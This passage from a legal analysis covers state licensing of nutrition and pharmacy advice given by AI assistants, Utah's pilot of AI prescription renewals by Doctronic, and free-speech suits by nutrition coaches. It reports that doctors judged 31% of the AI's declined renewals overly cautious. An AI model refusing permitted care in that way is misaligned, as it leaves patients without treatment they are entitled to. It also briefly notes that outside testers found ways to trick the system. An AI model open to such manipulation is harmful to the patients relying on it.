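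Under Florida's act, an unlicensed person may not "engage for remuneration in dietetics and nutrition practice or nutrition counseling," or present himself as a practitioner of either. The ban on practice applies only to paid work. A retired cook who plans a neighbor's meals as a favor has not violated the act, but he would violate it by presenting himself as a nutrition counselor, even if he charged nothing. Knowingly practicing for pay without a license is a first-degree misdemeanor under the act, although Florida's general statute on unlicensed health care makes unlicensed practice a felony.

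Before 2020, the health department applied these rules to individualized advice for any paying client, whatever the client's health. On June 30, 2020, Governor Ron DeSantis signed an amendment that added a broad exemption, now section 468.505(1)(n). The text in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) covers any person who provides "information, wellness recommendations, or advice concerning nutrition," and it allows payment. The exemption does not mention individualized advice, but the ordinary meaning of "advice" includes it. The health department evidently agreed, because it argued in court that the amendment covered the coach's business of giving individualized advice.

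The exemption has two conditions. The adviser may not use the title of dietitian, nutritionist or nutrition counselor, or anything that implies it. The client may not be under a medical doctor's direct care and supervision for "a disease or medical condition requiring nutrition intervention." Obesity and weight loss do not count, so a coach may sell a weight-loss diet to a client under a doctor's care for obesity. The Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the amendment kept the ban on paid advice to clients under a doctor's care for other conditions that require nutrition intervention.

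This line depends on medical supervision as well as illness. Suppose two men have diabetes, and one sees his doctor every three months while the other has not seen a doctor in five years. Read literally, the exemption lets an unlicensed coach sell a diabetic diet only to the second man, even though he has nobody to notice if the diet goes wrong.

The word "requiring" is also ambiguous. NANP tells its Florida members to turn away clients whose doctors have prescribed a nutrition intervention as part of treatment. Practitioners can check this, since clients usually know whether a doctor has ordered a special diet. But the statute refers to a condition that requires intervention, and a court could find that kidney disease requires one even if the doctor never mentioned food.

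The 2026 bill would have replaced this line with a restriction on medical nutrition therapy. It would also have dropped payment as a condition of the ban on practice, so a free service could have violated the ban. Only dietitians could have treated "complex" cases, which included patients with several interacting illnesses, while licensed nutritionists could have treated simpler ones. The woman's diabetes and kidney disease would probably have made her case complex. The bill died in committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate (2026), and the 2020 exemption survived.

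### Whether an assistant fits an exemption

Florida's list of exemptions does not mention software, apps or AI. Even the failed 2026 bill defined telehealth as a service between "a practitioner in one location" and an individual in another. A company that offers an AI assistant therefore has to fit it into categories that legislators wrote for people.

The exemption for general nutrition information is the most common and the easiest for an AI assistant to use. Florida's act protects "the free dissemination of information" about nutrition, along with classes and speeches. According to NANP, unlicensed practitioners in states with practice restrictions may give general information but may not individualize dietary recommendations or assess a client's nutrient status. The Florida bill and a similar Georgia bill would have allowed people to state "nonindividualized" amounts of essential nutrients.

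An assistant fits this exemption when it explains why people with kidney disease often limit potassium, or when it gives every such user the same sample menu. It no longer fits when it uses the woman's blood test to set a potassium limit for her. The plan combines published guidelines with numbers she supplied, which is much the same as what a dietitian does. If that counted as only disseminating information, as the company might argue, the restriction on practice would cover almost nothing.

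Many states separately exempt food and supplement sellers. The American Nutrition Association's *How State Practice Laws Affect You* describes this exemption as allowing retailers to offer guidance about the products they sell. A supermarket's chatbot that explains how to cook lentils would qualify more easily than a general-purpose assistant whose maker sells no food. Florida withdraws the exemption from anyone who practices dietetics or nutrition counseling for a fee, so a shop that sells protein powder could not rely on it to offer a paid diet service.

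Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other licensed professionals may give nutrition advice within their own professions. Florida also allows people whom these professionals employ and supervise to give it. An AI assistant has no license, and it is hard to describe software as "employed". A clinic has a much better argument that it is following the law if its doctor checks each meal plan before a patient sees it, because the doctor is then giving the advice.

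Florida's exemption for weight-control programs comes closer to describing a software product. Anyone may run such a program if a dietitian has reviewed it, a dietitian is available for consultation, and the operator makes no change without a dietitian's prior approval. A diet app with a fixed set of menus could meet those terms. Meeting them would be harder for a language model, because it writes a new plan for each user and its maker may update it several times a year. A court would have to decide whether the "program" is the model, its instructions or each plan it produces. The exemption would not cover the kidney patient's request in any case, because her plan is not for weight control.

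A few states have broader exemptions for unlicensed health workers. Minnesota exempts alternative and complementary care providers, and New Mexico has an Unlicensed Health Care Practice Act. In Mississippi and Missouri, certified nutrition specialists may provide any nutrition service except medical nutrition therapy if they make certain disclosures to clients. An AI assistant can display these disclosures but doesn't have the specialist's credential.

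In Florida, the best fit is the 2020 exemption, which covers "any person" and requires no training, employer or disclosure. If the company counts as a person for this purpose, as it may under medical practice acts, it can safely answer most ordinary diet questions. It could also ask each user about diagnoses, current doctors and prescribed diets before giving a plan, as NANP recommends for human practitioners. The drawback is that sick users would get only general information, while healthy users would get personal plans.

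### The meal plan in Florida and New York

If the assistant gives the woman the individualized plan instead of the sample menu, that is dietetics and nutrition practice under Florida's definitions. The assistant used her weight and blood tests to assess her needs and then recommended a diet.

If the user is on a free plan, the company can argue that it did not act "for remuneration." That defense is strong when nobody pays for the service, but weaker if the company sells advertising beside its answers, because the statute does not require the money to come from the client. The question is closer when the user pays for a subscription, as it is under Texas's medical practice act. Florida's text lacks the word "indirectly," which helps the company a little, but the subscriber is still paying for a service that includes meal plans.

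Whether the 2020 exemption covers a subscriber's plan then depends on her medical care. Diabetes and kidney disease both commonly call for changes in diet. If she is under a doctor's direct care for either condition, the exemption does not apply, and the state has the better argument that the company broke the law. A woman who knows the stage of her kidney disease is probably seeing a doctor, but if she has none, the exemption protects the same plan.

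A criminal conviction under the act would also require proof that the company acted knowingly. The company could argue that nobody there knew who she was or what she had asked. That argument would be weaker if she had connected her hospital records and the assistant had used her kidney doctor's notes to write the menu. Even then, a court might hesitate to treat data in a computer system as the company's knowledge.

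New York's dietetics law doesn't restrict the plan. The state certifies dietitians and nutritionists and protects their certified titles. According to a memo published by the New York State Senate in support of a licensing bill, anyone may provide medical nutrition therapy, "regardless of training or competency." The memo's author had a reason to stress how little the law forbids, but the American Nutrition Association also lists New York as a state without an exclusive scope of practice. The assistant may therefore give the woman a detailed plan, for money, as long as it does not claim to be a certified dietitian or nutritionist.

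An open dietetics law doesn't remove every risk, because a diet meant to control diabetes is arguably medical treatment, and the Academy describes medical nutrition therapy that way. The conflict is greatest in California, which protects only dietitians' titles but makes it a crime to treat "any ailment" without a license. If a prosecutor applied that ban to meal plans, people would need a medical license for work that the state's dietetics law leaves open to everyone. Courts would have good reason to resist that reading, at least when the plan doesn't tell a patient to change her medicine.

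### A user with no diagnosed disease

Now suppose the woman is healthy and wants a week of meals with enough protein for marathon training. She gives the assistant the same kind of information, including her weight and recent blood tests, and gets an equally detailed plan.

The answer changes in Florida. The plan still meets the definition of dietetics and nutrition practice, but the 2020 licensing exemption applies, even if she pays, because no doctor is treating her for a disease. The company only has to keep the assistant from calling itself a nutritionist or using a similar title. Before the amendment, selling her the plan would have required a license. The answer would also change in Illinois, Maryland and North Carolina, which require a license for medical nutrition therapy, because the plan no longer treats a disease.

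The plan was already lawful in New York, and it remains lawful if the client has no disease. That change may not help the company in Alabama and South Dakota. If those states forbid even a credentialed nutrition specialist to counsel healthy clients, a software company that sells individualized plans would need its own exemption. Delaware is uncertain because it requires a license for the "practice of dietetics and nutrition therapy," a phrase that does not obviously exclude a healthy runner's diet.

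The woman's blood tests could complicate even the Florida case. If they show that her kidneys are failing and no doctor has noticed, the assistant can still plan a low-potassium diet under the 2020 exemption, because nobody is treating her for the disease. But telling her that she has kidney disease would be a diagnosis, which requires a medical license in Florida.

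## Pharmacy and prescribing law, and Utah's automated prescription renewals

The man on warfarin asks about drugs, so a third kind of practice act, the pharmacy act, is also relevant. Pharmacy acts regulate the supply of drugs as well as advice about them, so most of their rules don't cover an assistant that supplies nothing. An AI system that authorizes prescriptions faces stricter restrictions, some of them federal. Utah has suspended its own restrictions for a few companies, starting with Doctronic.

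### What pharmacy acts reserve

Many state pharmacy acts draw on a model act from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy. The model act's definition of pharmacy practice includes interpreting prescriptions, dispensing drugs, reviewing a patient's drug regimen and counseling patients. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a woman who takes a drug for her heart rhythm. The pharmacist reads the order, checks the dose and looks for interactions with her other drugs. If the combination could disturb her heartbeat, he calls the doctor. Otherwise he fills and labels the bottle and tells her how to take the pills.

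In 1990, Congress made both the review and the counseling standard practice by attaching conditions to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Before a pharmacy fills a Medicaid prescription, someone must screen it for problems such as wrong doses and drug interactions, including serious ones with nonprescription drugs. The pharmacist must also offer to discuss the drug, and the law's list of suggested topics includes what to do about a missed dose. Most states extended these duties to other patients. Pharmacists are therefore expected to handle both of the warfarin patient's questions.

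Even so, pharmacy acts don't clearly reserve all drug sales and advice for pharmacists. A supermarket can sell ibuprofen without a pharmacist, and websites have long let people enter two drugs and read a warning about the combination. Most of a pharmacist's duties also arise when filling a prescription, so it is uncertain whether reviewing someone's drugs without one to fill counts as practicing pharmacy. The model act defines patient counseling as communication by a pharmacist, so a software company could argue that its product never counsels patients. A board would reply that the definition describes a pharmacist's duty and doesn't permit anyone else to perform it.

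Software makers can argue that some medical acts apply only to human beings. That argument is weaker under pharmacy law, which also licenses businesses. Drugstore chains, for example, hold permits in their own names. But a business with a permit must usually name a licensed pharmacist who is responsible for how the pharmacy runs.

### Machines, remote pharmacies and interaction checks

Having a named pharmacist has made it easier for states to accept automation. Hospitals keep drugs in computerized cabinets that usually release a dose to a nurse only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. California lets pharmacies run machines that dispense directly to patients, but a pharmacist must review the prescription first and be available to the patient by video. In 2001, North Dakota began letting some rural drugstores open without a pharmacist on site. A technician there fills the prescription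 while a pharmacist in another town checks the work on a screen and counsels the patient.

Pharmacy software already does much of the checking for drug interactions. It compares each new prescription with the patient's record and displays a warning if it finds a problem, which the pharmacist may override. In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), a Michigan drugstore chain had advertised a computer system that would catch harmful drug combinations. The system flagged an interaction between a patient's antidepressant and his new cold medicine, but a technician overrode the warning, and the patient had a stroke. The state's court of appeals let the lawsuit proceed because the chain, by advertising the system, had taken on a duty to use it with care.

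According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), most states allow a pharmacist to refill a long-term medicine when the prescriber can't be reached. Arizona and Oklahoma allow this only in declared emergencies. In Utah, the pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed, without seeing the patient's full medical record. The memorandum cites this as a precedent for letting software renew prescriptions on limited information. It is a fair precedent for the amount of information, but a pharmacist makes the decision under a license that can be revoked.

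### Why prescribing is harder to automate than advice

People can follow an assistant's advice to eat less salt on their own, but they need a prescription to lawfully buy a drug such as warfarin. Section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires that the prescription come from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug." The rule binds the pharmacy as well as the would-be prescriber, because dispensing the drug without such a prescription breaks federal law.

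Congress left the states to decide whom to license. Utah, for example, has extended prescribing to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists. A state could try to add software to its list of prescribers, but whether software can be a "practitioner" under the federal act would still be a federal question.

The same rule covers renewals. A refill draws on a quantity the prescriber has already authorized, such as two more bottles after the first. Once the refills run out, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorization even if the drug and dose stay the same. Utah officials often use the two words interchangeably, but the state's program concerns renewals.

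The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would change the federal definition of a licensed practitioner to include an AI system if a state statute authorized the system to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, cleared or authorized it as a device. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025, two years after a similar one. Utah's sandbox might not meet the state statute requirement, because it relies on an agreement to suspend enforcement and no Utah statute names software as a prescriber.

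The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had not changed the law by July 2026, when the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws still did not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### The agreement with Doctronic

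Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a regulatory sandbox, a program in which a state suspends specific rules for a company under agreed conditions. The agency that enforces a rule must also sign the agreement to suspend it. For health professions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for Utah residents for 12 months. All three parties had signed the agreement by October 24, 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The state announced it on January 6, 2026.

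A patient opens a free account, proves their identity and photographs their pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, recent tests and other drugs. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the answers conflict or suggest a complication, it must pass the case to a doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. According to TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026), the software also verifies that the patient is physically in Utah. The fee was $4 per renewal, according to *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (2026) from techdatorom, a minor news site.

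The original drug list has 192 entries, including statins, antidepressants, birth control pills and thyroid hormone. It excludes controlled substances and injectables. The list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several muscle relaxants, although TownLift, citing Politico, reported that pain drugs were also excluded. The software is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug or change a dose, and patients have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

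The plan was to reduce doctors' review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor would approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would still review every decision, but only afterward. After that, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system, and they can refer it to a Doctronic doctor in any phase.

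### Which rules Utah waived

The Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It also relaxed parts of the state's telehealth law for the AI, including the requirement to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. The waiver covers only renewals, so Doctronic's free chatbot remains subject to the ordinary medical practice act.

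Under another waiver, the division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handles, provided that the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This fits poorly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which assures the public that a licensed doctor stands behind every order and that licensing standards are "untouched." A patient can still sue the doctor, but the state has given up its usual means of enforcing those standards when a doctor only lends a name to the AI's renewals.

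The agreement leaves federal law in force, and the argument that the renewals comply with it also depends on the named doctor. According to the office, each prescription is issued under a doctor's license, and the doctor approves it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. This argument is convincing in the first phase, when a doctor reads every request, but in the third phase most renewals would reach the pharmacy without any doctor having seen them. Doctronic could compare its protocol to the standing orders under which nurses give flu shots, although a nurse is a licensed person who judges whether the order fits the patient. The federal text seems to favor the skeptics, since it requires a practitioner's prescription and a protocol leaves the individual decision to software.

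A dispute may never reach court. The Associated Press reported that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene. But the agency could still intervene later, and pharmacies that filled the prescriptions would share the legal risk.

Doctronic must send the state monthly reports on renewals accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and user complaints. It must also report any harm it learns of. Either side may end the agreement at any time, and patients keep all their legal remedies. The 2025 agreement has no insurance clause, but the office now says every company in the program must carry malpractice coverage for AI errors or self-insure. Doctronic says it has such a policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, said that courts had not decided who is liable for such errors, mostly because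 no one had brought them the question.

### The first five months of results

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests during the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI declined to renew the other 28% and sent them to doctors, who judged this decision right in 69% of cases and overly cautious in 31%.

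Out of 100 typical requests, the AI would approve 72. The first doctor would accept about 66 of these and hesitate over six or seven. After a second look, about two would still lack a doctor's support. Of the 28 requests the AI held back, doctors would have renewed about nine.

The 91% agreement rate is the more informative of the two. A second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had declined to approve it, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. According to State of Utah slides, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. That suggests the AI is no more erratic than a doctor working from the same answers, but the comparison can't detect errors that both would make because the patient left something out.

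The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which benefits from high agreement, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and said the disagreements so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, but officials thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. A doctor still had to authorize every renewal at that stage, so the lack of serious incidents is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. Even the whole first phase would be too small to detect rare harms. If none of 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80.

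There was less evidence of benefit. The office had heard that patients liked the round-the-clock service and support for several languages, but had no robust data on whether they took their medicines more reliably. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that friction in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. His examples of friction included patients being unable to afford their medicines, which a renewal service doesn't fix.

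### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued on clinical grounds that no renewal is routine, because each one is a chance to check for side effects, adjust the dose and ask whether the drug still works. A patient who renews without this review may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

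The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the AI asked the questions a doctor would ask, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also suggested that the board should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting, and reminded members that the board's role is advisory. The doctors who advise the state on medical licensing therefore could not block the program.

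The reply about doctors' approval answered the board only for the first phase, because the plan was to remove that approval afterward. Two weeks later, the state conceded more of the clinical point in a policy memorandum. A Surescripts record shows what a patient has collected from pharmacies, but it omits blood tests, blood-pressure readings and doctors' notes. The state acknowledged that this missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the program treats. A pharmacist can supply some of this information. For a patient taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, the pharmacist can take a blood-pressure reading, which the AI can't do (Drug Topics, 2026).

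Officials still decided against requiring full medical records. Such a rule would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate the office cited. The office instead recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note why any declined. It also argued that many human prescribers work without full records, and that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

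The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the same memorandum called for laboratory tests before renewals of some drugs on the list, including the diuretic chlorthalidone and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and has since removed both it and the headache medicine butalbital.

The state has tightened the first phase too. Originally the whole program could advance after 250 patients. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. If the groups match the nine drug classes in the original list, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can send prescriptions in every group unreviewed.

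Doctronic's founders described the drug list as very conservative and hoped to add injectables such as GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. They also planned to tune the system to approve more requests, because doctors had often found it overly cautious. That would spare some patients a delay, but the system could also approve inappropriate requests that it now catches.

### An "AI doctor" that does not practice medicine

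Athni points out that Doctronic markets its platform as an AI doctor while telling users that it is unlicensed and does not practice medicine. The company's application to the state relied on its own study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*. In the study's 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans aligned in 99.2%.

According to the policy memorandum, the terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service created no doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so a patient injured by a wrong renewal could have recovered at most about $200 if a court had enforced the cap.

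Officials objected that Doctronic was "as a functional matter" exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. They proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and, for renewals, removing both the cap and the denial of a doctor–patient relationship. The office now bars companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

Utah can make the wording of a chatbot's disclaimers a condition of staying in its prescription renewal program. Other states lack this power, and a medical board that objects to a chatbot's fine print usually has to prove a violation in court. But Utah's power applies only to what the agreement covers, which does not include Doctronic's free chatbot.

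### What has happened since July 2026

The dispute with the medical board has eased. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the policy office. New proposals go to that group before approval, and outside evaluators will also vet the proposals.

The program has grown beyond Doctronic. Legion Health received permission in the spring to renew some psychiatric medicines. In October, Utah added three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI runs the new renewal service and Expect Fitness runs the therapy service. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Two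 health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

Nolla Health's acne service is the largest legal step because its AI may diagnose as well as prescribe. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that it costs from $4.99 a month. The state limits the service to creams and gels for adults with milder acne who are not pregnant or breastfeeding. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. Nolla can apply to switch to weekly retrospective review only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI never misses a rule that should have stopped it. A severe injury would return every decision to doctors.

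Those terms are stricter than Doctronic's original ones. But Mello had warned that approving one use of AI in health care tends to lead quickly to much wider use, and Utah authorized AI diagnosis nine months after it announced automated renewals.

Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026. It could continue only if the office granted an extension, which is not automatic.

Other states have legal frameworks they could use to follow Utah. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists sandbox frameworks in Texas, Arizona and Delaware, and Doctronic has held talks with Arizona and Wyoming. Utah's argument based on pharmacists' emergency refills would be harder to make in Arizona, which allows those refills only during declared emergencies. In Delaware, a company would need an exception to the state's ban on medical practice by nonhuman entities. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September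 2025, would let AI developers seek waivers of federal rules for up to ten years. This could matter more than another state's program because no state can waive the federal prescription requirement.

### The man who takes warfarin

A general-purpose assistant is legally safe if it repeats the leaflet's standard advice to the man, because the information is public and the assistant dispenses nothing. He should not add ibuprofen unless his doctor agrees. If he misses a dose, he should take it as soon as he remembers on the same day, never double the next one, and let his clinic know. A pharmacist would give much the same answer at the counter.

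The legal risk rises if the assistant reviews his full list of medicines, notes that he also takes aspirin and has had a stomach ulcer, and tells him that ibuprofen would be especially dangerous for him. That closely resembles the drug regimen review in the model pharmacy act. A board could argue that the act reserves this review for pharmacists even when no one is filling a prescription. The company could answer that the review is part of dispensing, and that boards have long tolerated websites that check for drug interactions. I think the company has the better argument in most states, because the law is built around the supply of drugs and a board would look odd punishing a correct warning about a dangerous combination.

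Setting a warfarin patient's dose for tonight from his last clotting test lies outside a pharmacist's ordinary scope, because pharmacists in warfarin clinics generally adjust doses under an agreement with a doctor. A state would more naturally charge the company under its medical practice act. In California, setting a new dose for a particular patient fits section 2052's ban on unlicensed prescribing, even if he already has the tablets at home. The federal prescription rule would matter less, because no pharmacy has to dispense anything.

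Doctronic could not do this even in Utah, because warfarin is not on its list and the AI may not change the dose of any drug. If the man took apixaban instead and mentioned ibuprofen when asking for a renewal, the safeguards proposed in May would require the software to stop and bring in a doctor. A general-purpose assistant has no agreement with the state like Doctronic's, so it has no comparable obligation to stop.

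## Free-speech challenges by nutrition coaches and other unlicensed advisers

Human advisers accused of practicing without a license have argued for decades that the state is punishing their speech. Two of the most detailed court records come from cases about dietary advice. Before *Chiles v. Salazar*, federal judges disagreed about whether these cases raised a serious First Amendment question.

### Justice White's personal nexus test

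The main test came from *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case about investment newsletters. Lowe, the president of a registered investment advisory company, had several convictions for offenses involving investments. The Securities and Exchange Commission revoked the company's registration and barred him from working with any investment adviser. He kept publishing newsletters about the market, and the commission sued to stop him. A majority of the justices sided with Lowe without deciding the First Amendment question, because they read the federal statute to exclude newsletters like his. Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, thought the statute did cover the newsletters, so he had to decide whether applying it to them violated the First Amendment.

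White accepted that a government may set entry requirements for a profession, including one practiced through speech, if they have a rational connection to a person's fitness to practice. Whether such a rule regulates a profession or speech itself depended, in his view, on the relationship between the speaker and the listener. Someone practices a profession when he "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and claims to exercise judgment for that client in light of the client's own needs. A government may require a license to give such advice. Without this "personal nexus," a licensing requirement restricts speaking or publishing, and the First Amendment applies.

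Under White's test, the state can require a license for an adviser who studies a widow's savings and tells her to sell her airline shares, but not for a columnist who gives the same advice, in the same words, to 10,000 readers he knows nothing about.

White's opinion was not binding, but lower courts adopted it. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Bargil, McNamara and Sherman list five federal appeals courts that relied on it between 2011 and 2015. These courts developed a doctrine of "professional speech," under which states could restrict one-on-one advice to clients without meeting the usual First Amendment standards. Some judges criticized the doctrine, including Diarmuid O'Scannlain of the Ninth Circuit, who warned that it let governments escape the First Amendment by playing a "labeling game."

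### What *NIFLA* rejected and what it kept

The Supreme Court rejected the professional-speech doctrine in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) (*NIFLA*). California required licensed pregnancy centers, many run by Christian opponents of abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost family planning services, including abortion. The Ninth Circuit had upheld the notice under the lower scrutiny it used for professional speech.

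The Supreme Court reversed. It found no tradition of treating professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category, and wrote that "speech is not unprotected merely because it is uttered by 'professionals.'" The justices also worried that a state could reduce any group's speech rights just by requiring its members to be licensed.

In NIFLA v. Becerra, the Supreme Court recognized two exceptions to full First Amendment protection for professionals' speech, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit later summarized. A state may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in their commercial speech. It may also regulate professional conduct, even if the conduct involves some speech. The Supreme Court's example of the second exception was a Pennsylvania law that made doctors give patients certain information before an abortion, because that speech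 was part of a medical procedure the state could regulate. The notice California required of pregnancy centers was not tied to a procedure, since the centers had to post it whether or not anyone wanted one.

*NIFLA* left open two questions that states could argue in their favor. The justices said there might still be a persuasive reason to treat professional speech differently, but that they didn't need to decide because California's notice failed even intermediate scrutiny. The case also involved centers that already had licenses, so the Court did not decide whether a state could silence someone for lacking one. In later cases, unlicensed advisers quoted the Court's rejection of "professional speech" as a separate category, while states quoted its exception for professional conduct.

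### The blogger and the red pen

The first of the two nutrition cases began before *NIFLA*. In February 2009, Steve Cooksey arrived at a hospital on the verge of a diabetic coma and learned that he had type 2 diabetes. Licensed dietitians told him to eat a high-carbohydrate, low-fat diet. He instead adopted a low-carbohydrate, high-fat "Paleolithic" diet of foods such as meat, fish, nuts and vegetables. By his account, which the courts had to accept at that stage of the case, his blood sugar returned to normal, he stopped taking insulin and he lost 78 pounds.

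In 2010, Cooksey started a website, Diabetes Warrior, with a disclaimer that he had no medical training. As Judge Thacker recounted in *Steve Cooksey v. Michelle Futrell* (2013), Cooksey used the site to answer selected readers' questions in an advice column, mentor other readers for free, and sell coaching. One package cost $197 a month and included eight emails and 20 phone calls of 15 minutes each.

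On January 12, 2012, Cooksey went to a nutrition seminar for diabetics at a church near his home in North Carolina. The speaker, who directed diabetic services at a local hospital, recommended a high-carbohydrate diet. Cooksey disagreed during the question period, and someone in the room reported him to the state's dietetics board for practicing without a license.

The board's executive director phoned Cooksey to say that he and his website were under investigation. She told him to take down the coaching packages and mentioned that the board could seek an injunction. Unlicensed practice was also a misdemeanor, and each act counted as a separate offense. A state regulation applied the rules to anyone who gave such advice electronically, even from outside North Carolina. Cooksey removed the packages.

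Two weeks later, the director emailed Cooksey printouts of his website that she and the board's complaint committee had marked in red pen. They had drawn large X's through the coaching packages. Beside his reply to a reader who wanted to add whipping cream to her diet, they wrote that he was "assessing and advising," which required a license. They did not object to his posting a meal plan, but he could not start "recommending it directly to people" who wrote to him. In effect, the board was applying White's personal nexus test, since it objected to individual advice but left Cooksey free to promote his diet to the public.

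The Institute for Justice, the public-interest law firm that represented Cooksey, has published some of the sentences the board marked. In one, Cooksey suggested that a reader's friend "eat as I do and exercise as best they can," which is much like what people tell their friends every day. In another, he said that a man needed to get off the "carb up and shoot up" treatment plan, apparently meaning a diet of carbohydrates followed by insulin injections. The board had some reason for concern, because a diabetic who stopped taking insulin on such advice could become seriously ill.

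Cooksey stopped giving personal advice on the site. In April 2012, the board closed the complaint but reserved the right to keep monitoring him. He sued the next month. A federal district court dismissed the case for lack of standing, finding that he had not suffered the kind of injury that lets a person sue, because the board had made no formal decision and he had changed his website voluntarily.

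The Fourth Circuit reversed in 2013. It held that people suffer an injury when they censor themselves because of a reasonable fear of punishment. The test is whether the government's actions would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. The court thought that a phone call from the board's top official, 19 pages marked up in red ink and a promise of continued monitoring would deter such a person. Cooksey also faced a credible threat of prosecution, because he had no license and the act plausibly covered what he had been writing.

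The board had argued that Cooksey had no speech right to defend because its act regulated a profession and did not restrict speech. The judges replied that this argument addressed the merits of his claim before settling whether he had standing to bring it, and they sent the merits question back to the district court.

That court never answered the question. The board issued new guidelines on February 9, 2015, according to Sherman's *Free Speech Victory for "Caveman" Blogger!* (2015). Hot Air's *"Caveman" blogger wins right to blog advice about food and fitness* (2015) quotes an Associated Press report that Cooksey dropped his lawsuit in return. The guidelines let people give "ordinary diet advice" without a license, according to the Institute for Justice's *Victory for 'Caveman' Blogger in Free Speech Fight* (2015). The firm says this includes paid advice. The word "ordinary" leaves it unclear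 whether the guidelines cover advice to a diabetic who takes insulin, and a settlement creates no precedent for other states. The lasting legal result is the ruling on standing, which lets an adviser sue once a board has credibly threatened him, without waiting for a fine.

### The health coach and the undercover email

Heather Kokesch Del Castillo's case decided the question that Cooksey's settlement had left open. She ran a health-coaching business, Constitution Nutrition, first in California, where she needed no license, and from 2015 in Florida, after the Air Force transferred her husband there. She had a bachelor's degree in geography, a master's in education and a health-coaching certificate from an unaccredited online school. She sold a six-month program of 13 sessions, with the first free and the rest $95 each.

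Before their first session, Del Castillo's clients filled in a form about their health, including past illnesses and recent weight changes. She used the answers to tailor her advice on diet and exercise. She did not diagnose illnesses or contradict doctors, and she told clients with unusual symptoms, such as drastic weight loss, to see a doctor. If a client's doctor had listed foods to avoid, she set goals that fitted the list.

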